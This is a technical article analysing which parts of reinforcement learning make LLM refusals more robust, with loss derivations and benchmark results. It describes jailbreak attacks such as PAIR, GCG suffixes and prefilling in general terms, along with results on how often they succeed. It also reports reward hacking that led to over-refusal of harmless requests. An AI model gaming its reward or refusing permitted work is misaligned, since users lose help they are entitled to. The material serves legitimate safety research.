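# Which part of reinforcement learning makes refusals more robust: on-policy sampling, negative gradients or KL regularization

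## The three differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Developers first train the model to predict a large body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any document, including instructions for making a weapon. A later stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant and teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around these refusals, for example by disguising the request. A model's refusals are robust if it also refuses harmful prompts and jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

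Developers teach refusals in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example responses written by people or another model and raise the probability the model assigns them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and a person, a program or another model scores them. Training then shifts the model towards responses that score well. Many developers run SFT first and RL afterwards.

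Reinforcement learning (RL) differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least three ways. RL uses on-policy sampling, which means the model being trained generates the training responses and produces new ones as it changes. RL usually has a negative gradient, an update that lowers the probability of a particular response. RL also often includes KL regularization, a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. A developer can use any of these without the other two, so it makes sense to ask which matters for refusals.

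### The two losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make a number called the loss smaller. Let x be a prompt, y a response and π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where 𝒟 is a dataset of prompts and responses and 𝔼 means an average over it. As Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, put it, the target tokens are fixed in advance and never sampled from the model. Every example carries the same weight, but the loss is largest on responses that the model finds unlikely, so those pull hardest.

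The basic RL loss looks almost the same. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set it beside the SFT loss in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

RL researchers call the model a policy, and this is the policy-gradient loss. On-policy sampling enters under the expectation sign, where y now comes from π<sub>θ</sub> and not from the dataset. The negative gradient enters through A(x, y), the advantage, which measures how good a response is relative to other responses to the same prompt. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. KL regularization is not in the formula at all. A developer who wants it adds a further term,

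$$+\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the RL algorithm GRPO, describes the update for a family of methods using the same two components, a source of responses and a coefficient that multiplies each response's gradient. In SFT, the source is the dataset and the coefficient is always 1.

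### One prompt, four responses

A toy case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a model, faced with one particular harmful prompt, has only four possible responses.

| Response | Probability before training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the request | 0.70 | 0 |
| Refuses in its own words | 0.20 | 1 |
| Refuses in an outside teacher's words | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rambles without answering | 0.09 | 0 |

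The two refusals receive the same reward and differ only in how likely this model is to produce them. It is 20 times as likely to refuse in its own phrasing as in the teacher's.

SFT on the teacher's refusal raises the probability of a response to which the model initially assigns a probability of 0.01. The initial loss on that response is −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 1.6 nats for the model's own refusal. RL starts from responses the model produces. In a batch of ten, seven might comply, two might refuse in the model's own words and one might ramble. The teacher's wording would appear in only about one in ten batches of that size.

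GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the batch's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each refusal gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each of the other eight responses gets −0.5. The update makes the refusals more likely and the compliant answers and the ramble less likely.

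If we don't subtract the average reward, and each reward is 1 or 0, the two refusals get a coefficient of 1 and the other eight responses get 0, so those eight don't contribute to the update. Compliance still becomes less likely, but only because the probabilities must sum to one and the refusals have taken a larger share. **This version of RL is fully on-policy and has no negative gradient**, which makes it very useful for separating the effects of on-policy sampling and negative gradients.

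Averaged over a very large number of on-policy samples, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the direction of the update, because raising the probability of every response in proportion to how often the model already gives it leaves the model unchanged. The subtraction does change the size of the step and each actual update, which is computed from only a handful of samples. Switching off the negative gradient in on-policy training is therefore a smaller intervention than it sounds. When training on a fixed dataset, the direction is not guaranteed to stay the same, because the responses do not come from the current model.

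### Methods that combine the ingredients

**GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each against the rest. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a KL penalty with β = 0.04, though Lu and colleagues describe the penalty as optional and left it out of some of their runs. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the KL term still has a gradient. In the toy case, about 9% of groups of ten would contain no refusal, so their rewards would provide no training signal.

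**REINFORCE with 0/1 reward** is a simplified version without a baseline (the quantity subtracted from the reward). Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as equivalent to sampling from the model and running SFT on only the correct answers. The name REINFORCE can also refer to a method with a negative gradient. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists it among such methods because the version used there normalises the rewards, which lowers the probability of below-average responses.

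**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** also trains only on the model's own good responses, but it samples them once, before training starts. The responses are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the model changes. An online variant keeps resampling during training, which makes it very close to REINFORCE with 0/1 reward.

**DPO** (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from fixed pairs of responses, one preferred and one not. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO scores each response by how much more likely it is under the trained model than under the reference model, so the reference model is part of the loss and there is no separate penalty term.

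In **on-policy distillation**, the model being trained, called the student, generates a response, and a teacher model assesses every token of it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a common form in which the coefficient on a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's. If the student opens a compliant answer with a token that it gives a probability of 0.70 and the teacher gives 0.05, the coefficient is log(0.05/0.70), about −2.6, and training lowers that token's probability. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with something extra in its prompt, such as instructions or a worked example.

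| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient | KL regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No: fixed responses, usually from outside | No | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | No: the model's own responses, sampled once | No | No |
| REINFORCE, 0/1 reward, no baseline | Yes | No | Only if added |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| DPO | No: fixed pairs, often self-generated | Yes | No separate penalty; reference model inside the loss |
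| On-policy distillation | Yes | Yes, token by token | Only if added; the main loss pulls towards the teacher |

Two rows can differ in more than one way. *DeepSeekMath* compared three of these methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Online rejection sampling matched the version with fixed samples early in training and clearly beat it later, when the model had moved away from the one that produced those samples. This comparison is a fairly clean test of on-policy sampling. GRPO beat online rejection sampling, which *DeepSeekMath* attributes to GRPO's varying coefficients, which penalise some answers and reinforce others to different degrees. But GRPO also took its scores from a trained reward model, while online rejection sampling used a rule that checks the answer, so the second comparison does not test negative gradients alone. Both comparisons measured accuracy on mathematics problems,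 so neither bears directly on forgetting or harmlessness.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In this literature, *forward* KL puts the fixed distribution (the dataset, a teacher or the starting model) first and the model in training second, and *reverse* KL swaps them.

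If training lowers the toy model's compliance from 0.70 to 0.10 and raises refusal in its own words from 0.20 to 0.80, with the other two responses unchanged, the forward KL from the starting model is 1.08 nats and the reverse KL is 0.91. If compliance instead falls to 0.001 and the difference goes to the refusal, the forward KL rises to 4.29 nats, but the reverse KL reaches only 1.34. Forward KL grows without limit as the trained model stops giving a response that the starting model often gave, while reverse KL does so only when the trained model gives a response that the starting model almost never gave.

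Both directions are already present in the losses. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from the data to the model, since the two differ by a constant. RL with a KL penalty amounts to minimising a reverse KL. Its target is the distribution

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

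where ∝ means "proportional to". It takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward r, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A large β leaves the reference model almost as it was, and a small β concentrates on the highest-reward responses. Without the penalty this equivalence no longer holds.

Researchers often call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Song and Zheng illustrate the terms with a target that has two peaks and a model that can form only one. Minimising the forward KL stretches the model's peak across both and puts a good deal of probability in the gap between them. Minimising the reverse KL fits the model's peak to one of them and leaves the other uncovered. This contrast depends on the model being too simple to match the target, and it is not obvious how far that is true of a large language model.

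### Two meanings of staying close

Researchers often write that RL keeps a model close to where it started. They may mean the KL penalty in the loss, which a developer can adjust or remove, or the distance the model has moved by the end of training, which a researcher can measure whatever the loss was.

A model can stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty, so a short distance is not evidence that one was used. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models with GRPO and no KL penalty, and these still moved less and forgot less than the SFT models did. A penalty with a tiny β may also hardly restrain the model. Lambert reports that several 2026 training recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty, so "RL" in a recent paper may well mean RL without it.

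Two details complicate comparisons of distance. The penalty is a reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL from the starting model best predicted forgetting. Any KL figure also depends on the prompts used to compute it. A penalty computed on mathematics questions keeps the model near its old answers to such questions, but does not directly constrain how it responds to a request for malware.

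### How researchers measure robust refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that get a harmful response. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test built around this measure, with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only and the rest involving images. For a given behaviour, an attack method produces N prompts, the model responds to each, and a classifier marks each response 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The attack success rate is the average of those marks.

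Mazeika and colleagues found that under older metrics, which search the response for set phrases, changing only the number of tokens the model was allowed to generate could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. They fixed this number at 512. They also required a classifier to handle difficult cases, such as a response that opens with a refusal but then complies.

Phrase matching has other problems. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces a widely used list of refusal phrases that includes "never" and "is not", so a fully compliant answer containing either would count as a refusal. In the toy case, phrase matching would make the opposite error by counting the rambling response as a successful attack. This would give a success rate of 0.79, whereas a judge that evaluates content would give 0.70.

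Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed their benchmark around that second error. It has 313 forbidden prompts with checkable answers, and a language model grades each response:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here *refused* is 0 or 1, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Refusals and vague or incoherent answers score zero. The team compared several automatic graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. The StrongREJECT grader and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01 on average.

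A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on all of these tests, so a lower attack success rate means little on its own. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, does this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. WildJailbreak, a 2024 dataset built from tactics found in real conversations with chatbots, contains both harmful and harmless requests written in jailbreak form. Researchers can use the harmless ones to test whether a model has learned to recognise harm or merely to refuse odd-looking prompts.

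Attacks are either fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack is a prompt written in advance and applied unchanged to every model, such as a role-play template copied from the internet. An adaptive attack is tailored to the model being tested. For example, a program may search for a string of characters that makes the model comply, or a second language model may repeatedly rewrite the request based on the replies. Prefilling attacks, which start the model's reply with compliant words and let it continue, can be either kind. A low success rate for fixed attacks shows only that those prompts fail, and the model may have seen very similar prompts in training. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, but the result depends on how much effort the attacker makes.

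The way a benchmark generates responses can hide a change in the model. HarmBench takes a single response by always picking the most likely next token. On the toy prompt, that response complies, and it would still comply if training cut the probability of compliance from 0.70 to 0.55. Even a small probability of compliance matters, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the model complies 5% of the time, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting an answer.

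### Taught refusals and surviving refusals

"More robust refusals" can mean that newly taught refusals extend to attacks that the training did not include, or that a model's existing refusals survive training on an unrelated task. To test the first, researchers train a model to refuse and then try new attacks on it. To test the second, they take a model that already refuses well, train it on mathematics or customer service, and check whether it still refuses.

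Most of the experiments that isolate a single ingredient of RL measure forgetting, which is closer to the question of whether refusals survive, but many of them don't measure refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues measured what their language models had lost with six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, none of which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusals may plausibly fade along with other abilities, but that needs separate evidence.

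When a model already refuses reliably, staying close to it during training preserves the behavior the developer wants. The toy model, however, starts out complying with its prompt 70% of the time, so staying close to it would preserve that compliance. Any training that fixes this has to move the model a long way in forward KL, because the model must stop giving the response it used to give most often.

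## Whether reinforcement learning produces more robust refusals

It makes sense to check that RL makes refusals more robust before asking which part of it does so. The experiments below compare whole training methods, which usually differ in several parts at once. Nearly all the results are about harmlessness, not forgetting.

An early version of the claim comes from Kirk and colleagues (2023), who compared SFT with RL from human feedback. According to Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, the study found that SFT overfitted and did worse than RL on unfamiliar inputs, but RL produced less varied responses. Kirk and colleagues tested summarisation and instruction-following, so their result doesn't show whether refusals generalise in the same way.

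### SFT and RL on the same prompts

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared SFT and RL on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used STAR-1, a dataset of about 1,000 safety examples with responses from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For SFT, they trained on these responses for five epochs (passes through the data). For RL, the model wrote its own responses to STAR-1's prompts, and a separate reward model scored those responses. The RL algorithm, REINFORCE++, normalises the advantages and adds a KL penalty.

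They tested the resulting models on AttaQ and AIR-Bench. AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions, and another reward model scores the answers for safety from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench covers 314 kinds of risk and measures how often the model refuses. Higher scores are safer on both.

| Training | DeepSeek distil 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek distil 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
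| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL did best in every column, but it beat SFT on the STAR-1 dataset by only 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. Switching between STAR-1 and two other safety datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1, changed the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by as much as 0.39, so choosing the wrong SFT dataset would hurt far more than choosing SFT on STAR-1 over RL.

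The effect of SFT also depended heavily on the model. The same STAR-1 data raised the AttaQ score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model, by just 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues suspect this is because the DeepSeek model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so STAR-1's responses already resembled its own. To check, they measured the probability each model assigned to STAR-1's text, and it was higher for the DeepSeek model than for Granite. For RL on Granite, they report an average improvement of over 0.05.

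This is suggestive for on-policy sampling, since SFT worked best where its fixed responses were closest to what the model would have written. But Granite also has a different architecture and started with a higher safety score, which left it less room to improve. (The DeepSeek model did overtake it after SFT.)

The main comparison changed all three components at once, and RL also learned from the reward model's judgements. Jia and colleagues did not run targeted jailbreaks. They also did not test for over-refusal, so some of RL's lead on AIR-Bench could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Their reasoning results were mixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the DeepSeek model fell from 49.2% to 47.5% after SFT and scored 49.7% after RL, but Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher after SFT (59.8%) than after RL (58.3%).

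### Results on jailbreaks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, did test jailbreaks. Their method uses PPO, an older relative of GRPO that trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. The model first reasons about whether a request is safe and then answers. A program checks the answer for set refusal phrases and assigns a safety reward:

$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmless} \end{cases}$$

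Here V<sub>f</sub> is 1 if the response has the required format, V<sub>r</sub> is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and r<sub>f</sub> and r<sub>a</sub> are weights. A refusal raises the reward on a harmful prompt and lowers it by the same amount on a harmless one. A separate model can give an extra reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with SFT on short refusals and with SCoT, which teaches a model to copy written safety reasoning. WildGuardTest contains fixed prompts, while PAIR has a second language model rewrite each request and GCG adds a string of characters found by search. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the percentage of harmless but sensitive-looking requests that the model handled correctly.

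| Model | Training | WildGuardTest | PAIR | GCG | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.6 | 67.7 | 49.0 | 88.9 |
| | SFT on refusals | 18.5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 86.5 |
| | SCoT | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 74.9 |
| | AlphaAlign | 6.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 88.9 |
| | SFT on refusals | 3.8 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 84.4 |
| | SCoT | 11.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 76.8 |
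| | AlphaAlign | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 27.1 | 44.4 | 11.0 | 96.3 |
| | SFT on refusals | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 87.3 |
| | SCoT | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 89.4 |
| | AlphaAlign | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.1 |

These are strong results for RL, especially on the 3B models. On the 7B model, all three methods reduced PAIR's success rate to 0.2%, so RL's advantage is hard to see there.

AlphaAlign and the SFT methods differed in many ways besides sampling and the negative gradient. The SFT model that learned short refusals did not reason before answering, and only AlphaAlign had an explicit penalty for over-refusal. The SFT methods also used a larger set of examples. The evaluation applied the same phrase checker as the reward before passing responses to a safety classifier, which may favour a model that has learned to satisfy the checker. Zhang and colleagues describe the PAIR and GCG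 prompts as new benchmarks, which suggests that they may have prepared the attacks once and reused them instead of adapting them to each trained model.

AlphaAlign did less well when another group ran it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SFT on STAR-1, and with plain versions of GRPO and PPO that were rewarded only on whether the response was judged safe. The comparison used distilled DeepSeek models of three sizes. The table converts the paper's safety scores into attack success rates, in percent.

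| Training | PAIR 1.5B | PAIR 7B | PAIR 14B | WildJailbreak 1.5B | WildJailbreak 7B | WildJailbreak 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on STAR-1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| PPO | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| AlphaAlign | 14.9 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| SAVeR² | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

At every model size, SFT beat GRPO, PPO and AlphaAlign on PAIR but lost to all three on WildJailbreak, so whether RL looks more robust depends on the attack. The training prompts may be one reason. SAVeR², the new method, trains on a pool that includes jailbreaks collected from the internet. If GRPO and PPO used the same pool, their training prompts were more like WildJailbreak's than those in STAR-1 are.

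In Sun and colleagues' average of all their safety scores, SFT on STAR-1 is ahead of GRPO at 7B (82.8 against 78.7) and at 14B (87.2 against 82.1). But three of the eight scores come from a single benchmark, which also grades whether the model's reasoning is safe. On the other five, SFT averages 93.9 and GRPO 93.3 at 7B, and 95.5 and 93.1 at 14B. PPO is within 0.3 points of SFT at both sizes, so plain RL and SFT on good data perform about equally here.

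SAVeR² is also a form of GRPO, so on-policy sampling and negative gradients, which both methods use, do not by themselves explain its lead over plain GRPO. SAVeR² adds a short SFT warm-up, selects prompts of medium difficulty, scores reasoning and answers separately, and adjusts safety updates that conflict with reasoning ability. When Sun and colleagues removed its reward for avoiding malicious content, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 1.6% to 33.6%.

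### RL against preference methods

Comparing RL with DPO comes closer to testing on-policy sampling, because both methods have a negative gradient. Janiak and colleagues started from a LLaMA-7B model that had received SFT on ordinary instructions, then trained copies with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and has no reference model. They also tried best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates 16 responses and PPO's reward model picks one, with no further training.

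They tested the models on two sets of plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, from outside the training data. The figures are the percentages of these requests that the models answered at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Method | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 17.9 | 2.0 |
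| DPO | 11.0 | 2.4 |

The SFT row cannot be used to judge whether RL beats SFT, because that model was trained on no safety examples. The comparison between DPO and PPO is more informative. DPO learned from fixed pairs and did about as well as PPO, which is evidence against the idea that refusals need fresh samples to generalise.

However, the ranking may not hold for other models. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2 without PPO, the DPO model answered about 42% of the harmful requests in both sets, and the KTO model answered about 16%.

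Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, got a much worse result for RL. They trained Qwen2.5 base models, which had no prior post-training. DPO, KTO and BCO, a similar method, used a fixed dataset of compliant answers and refusals. GRPO used responses sampled from the model being trained, scored by a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. On the 7B model, GCG attacks succeeded 62% of the time after GRPO, compared with 37% after DPO, 21% after KTO and 14% after BCO. GRPO also had the lowest average robustness of the four methods at both model sizes.

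GRPO compared better with the other methods on SALAD, a broad safety benchmark. Attack success was 67% after GRPO, 68% after KTO and 79% after DPO, though it was 45% after BCO.

Haldar and colleagues blame reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. In their example, the 1.5B model refused to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. Refusing harmless requests helps explain GRPO's low scores on tests of general ability, but it is a strange explanation for a high attack success rate, which blanket refusals should lower. They did not report an over-refusal rate, so it's unclear how common such refusals were, particularly in the 7B model.

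Their other results suggest that on-policy sampling was not the problem. They designed a family of losses called f-GRPO, which also use the model's own samples and the same reward model but weight good and bad responses differently. On the 7B model, one version reduced GCG's success rate to 1.5% and SALAD's to 17%, better than DPO, KTO or BCO. With another version, the rates were 56% and 88%. The form of the loss evidently matters a great deal, even when the samples and rewards come from the same sources. Mixing f-GRPO with training on the fixed dataset gave the best overall score at 7B, but at 1.5B, training on the fixed dataset alone did best.

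### RL without SFT first

*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether RL needs the SFT stage that usually comes before it. In the full method, a Qwen3 model is trained to look up safety rules when needed, first with SFT on about 3,500 examples and then with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The reward comes mainly from Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe.

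They also tried RL alone, without the SFT stage or the rule lookup. This left a safety gap of more than 10 percentage points at all three model sizes, from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. The missing rule lookup may explain part of that gap.

A plausible mechanism, though, is that SFT makes refusals common enough for RL to sample and reward. As in the toy case, RL cannot reward a refusal when a group of samples contains none. The best-of-16 result also fits this explanation, since a reward model cannot select a refusal that is not among the 16 responses.

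But RL doesn't always need SFT first. Jia and colleagues applied RL directly to reasoning models and got slightly better results than with SFT. Zhang and colleagues also skipped SFT, but their prompt told the model to assess safety first and gave it a refusal to use for unsafe questions. They chose this template partly to make correct responses more likely at the start of training, so an instruction in the prompt may partly replace SFT.

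Wang and colleagues found that running RL after SFT modestly improved safety. The average share of safe responses on five harmful-prompt benchmarks rose from 96.0% to 98.9% for the 4B model, 97.2% to 99.0% for the 8B model and 97.6% to 98.6% for the 14B model. Ordinary GRPO reached 99.1% at 4B, so their new algorithm was not the source of the gain. However, the RL stage trained the models to satisfy the same family of classifier, Qwen3Guard, that later graded their responses.

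### Whether lower attack success came with more over-refusal

In several of these experiments, RL lowered over-refusal and attack success together. AlphaAlign handled harmless requests better than either SFT method on all three models, though on Qwen2.5-7B it did somewhat worse than the untrained model. For Wang and colleagues, over-refusal was where RL helped most:

| Qwen3 model | Over-refusal, SFT on STAR-1 | Over-refusal, their SFT | Over-refusal, their SFT then RL |
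|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 22.0% | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| 8B | 18.9% | 15.0% | 4.3% |
| 14B | 18.8% | 17.0% | 5.8% |

Much of this drop comes from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, where the 4B model's over-refusal rate fell from 47% to 6%. The training prompts came from the same collection, so this benchmark didn't really test the model on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. On XSTest, the 4B model's rate fell from 13.6% to 7.6%, a smaller but more convincing improvement.

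The reward seems to matter more here than the use of RL. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for answering sensitive but harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues trained SAVeR² with and without a similar reward. The version without it refused 48% of harmless requests on average, compared with 35% for SFT on STAR-1. Adding harmless prompts and rewards for answering them lowered SAVeR²'s refusal rate on harmless requests to 22%, while average safety fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%. Without that addition, RL would have produced the lower attack success rate partly by refusing too much.

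SFT can also learn from harmless examples, but the trade-off between over-refusal and safety was worse than with RL. When Wang and colleagues added STAR-1's harmless examples to the SFT data, the 4B model's over-refusal fell from 22.0% to 18.2%, but its safety also fell, from 90.2% to 83.1%. This is some evidence that RL makes it easier to improve both measures at once, though the RL stage also used different prompts and more training.

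Janiak and colleagues found few false refusals with either PPO or DPO, generally under 3% and at most about 5%. However, they counted refusals of ordinary instructions, which are much easier than the borderline prompts in XSTest. When they were choosing the strength of PPO's KL penalty, false refusals rose steeply once the divergence from the reference model went above 6, so they kept it below that level. This rise hints that a KL penalty may help prevent over-refusal, even if it does little for jailbreaks.

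### How large and consistent the gap is

The next table shows RL's lead in percentage points. A positive number means the RL model gave fewer harmful responses or, for AIR-Bench, refused more often. Multiple numbers are listed from the smallest model to the largest, except AlphaAlign's, which are for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order.

| Comparison | RL's lead | What changed together |
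|---|---|---|
| Jia: RL against SFT, AIR-Bench | +7, +7 | All three ingredients; reward model |
| Zhang: AlphaAlign against SFT on refusals, PAIR | +6.9, +7.0, 0.0 | On-policy sampling and negative gradient; reasoning, data, over-refusal penalty |
| Sun: GRPO against SFT, PAIR | −2.4, −3.8, −2.5 | On-policy sampling and negative gradient; reward, probably prompts |
| Sun: GRPO against SFT, WildJailbreak | +7.6, +9.6, +2.4 | As above |
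| Wang: SFT then RL against SFT, average | +2.9, +1.8, +1.0 | On-policy sampling and negative gradient; extra training, prompts, reward |
| Wang: RL alone against the full method | Worse by more than 10 | SFT stage and rule lookup removed |
| Janiak: PPO against DPO, BeaverTails | −6.9 | On-policy sampling and form of KL control; reward model |
| Janiak: PPO against DPO, DataAdvisor | +0.4 | As above |
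| Haldar: GRPO against DPO at 7B, GCG | −25.0 | As above |
| Haldar: GRPO against DPO at 7B, SALAD | +12.4 | As above |

**RL can produce more robust refusals than SFT, but it does not do so reliably.** Its lead over SFT that includes good safety data is usually under 10 points, and on PAIR it can disappear or reverse. The lead is larger when the SFT data suits the model badly. RL has no consistent lead over DPO. The choice of data, reward or loss often makes a bigger difference than the choice between RL and SFT.

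## Why training on a model's own outputs changes it less

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, SFT on safety data helped most in the model whose own writing already resembled the training responses. On-policy sampling guarantees that resemblance, because the model being trained writes every response. Two research groups argue that this is also why RL changes a model less than SFT does and damages fewer of its other abilities. Almost all of their evidence is about forgetting rather than harmlessness.

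### Filtering the model's own samples

In REINFORCE with 0/1 reward, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training discards the responses that score 0 and raises the probability of the rest. The slightly changed model then generates the next batch.

The checker removes bad responses and keeps every good one, however it is worded, so the good ones stay in the proportions in which the model produced them. The toy model from earlier refuses in its own words with probability 0.20 and in the teacher's words with probability 0.01. If we discard the compliant and rambling responses, about 95% of what remains is in the model's own words and about 5% is in the teacher's, the same 20-to-1 ratio as before.

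Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no distribution that always earns the reward is closer to the model, in KL divergence, than this filtered one. Write p for the model's distribution, S for the set of responses with reward 1, and p(S) for their total probability. Any distribution q that contains only responses from S satisfies

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

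where p(· | S) is p restricted to S and rescaled to sum to one. The last term is the same for every q. The first is zero when q equals p(· | S) and positive otherwise, so filtering gives the minimum. ThinkSafe, a method for training refusals, relies on this result too.

In the toy case, p(S) is 0.21, so any training that makes the model always refuse must move it at least −ln 0.21 = 1.56 nats.

| Where training ends | Own wording | Teacher's wording | Reverse KL from the start |
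|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own mix of refusals | 0.952 | 0.048 | 1.56 |
| Own wording only | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Teacher's wording only | 0 | 1 | 4.61 |

All three models refuse every time and earn the same reward. Moving all the probability to the teacher's wording makes the KL divergence ln 21, or about 3.0 nats, larger than the minimum, entirely because the phrasing changes.

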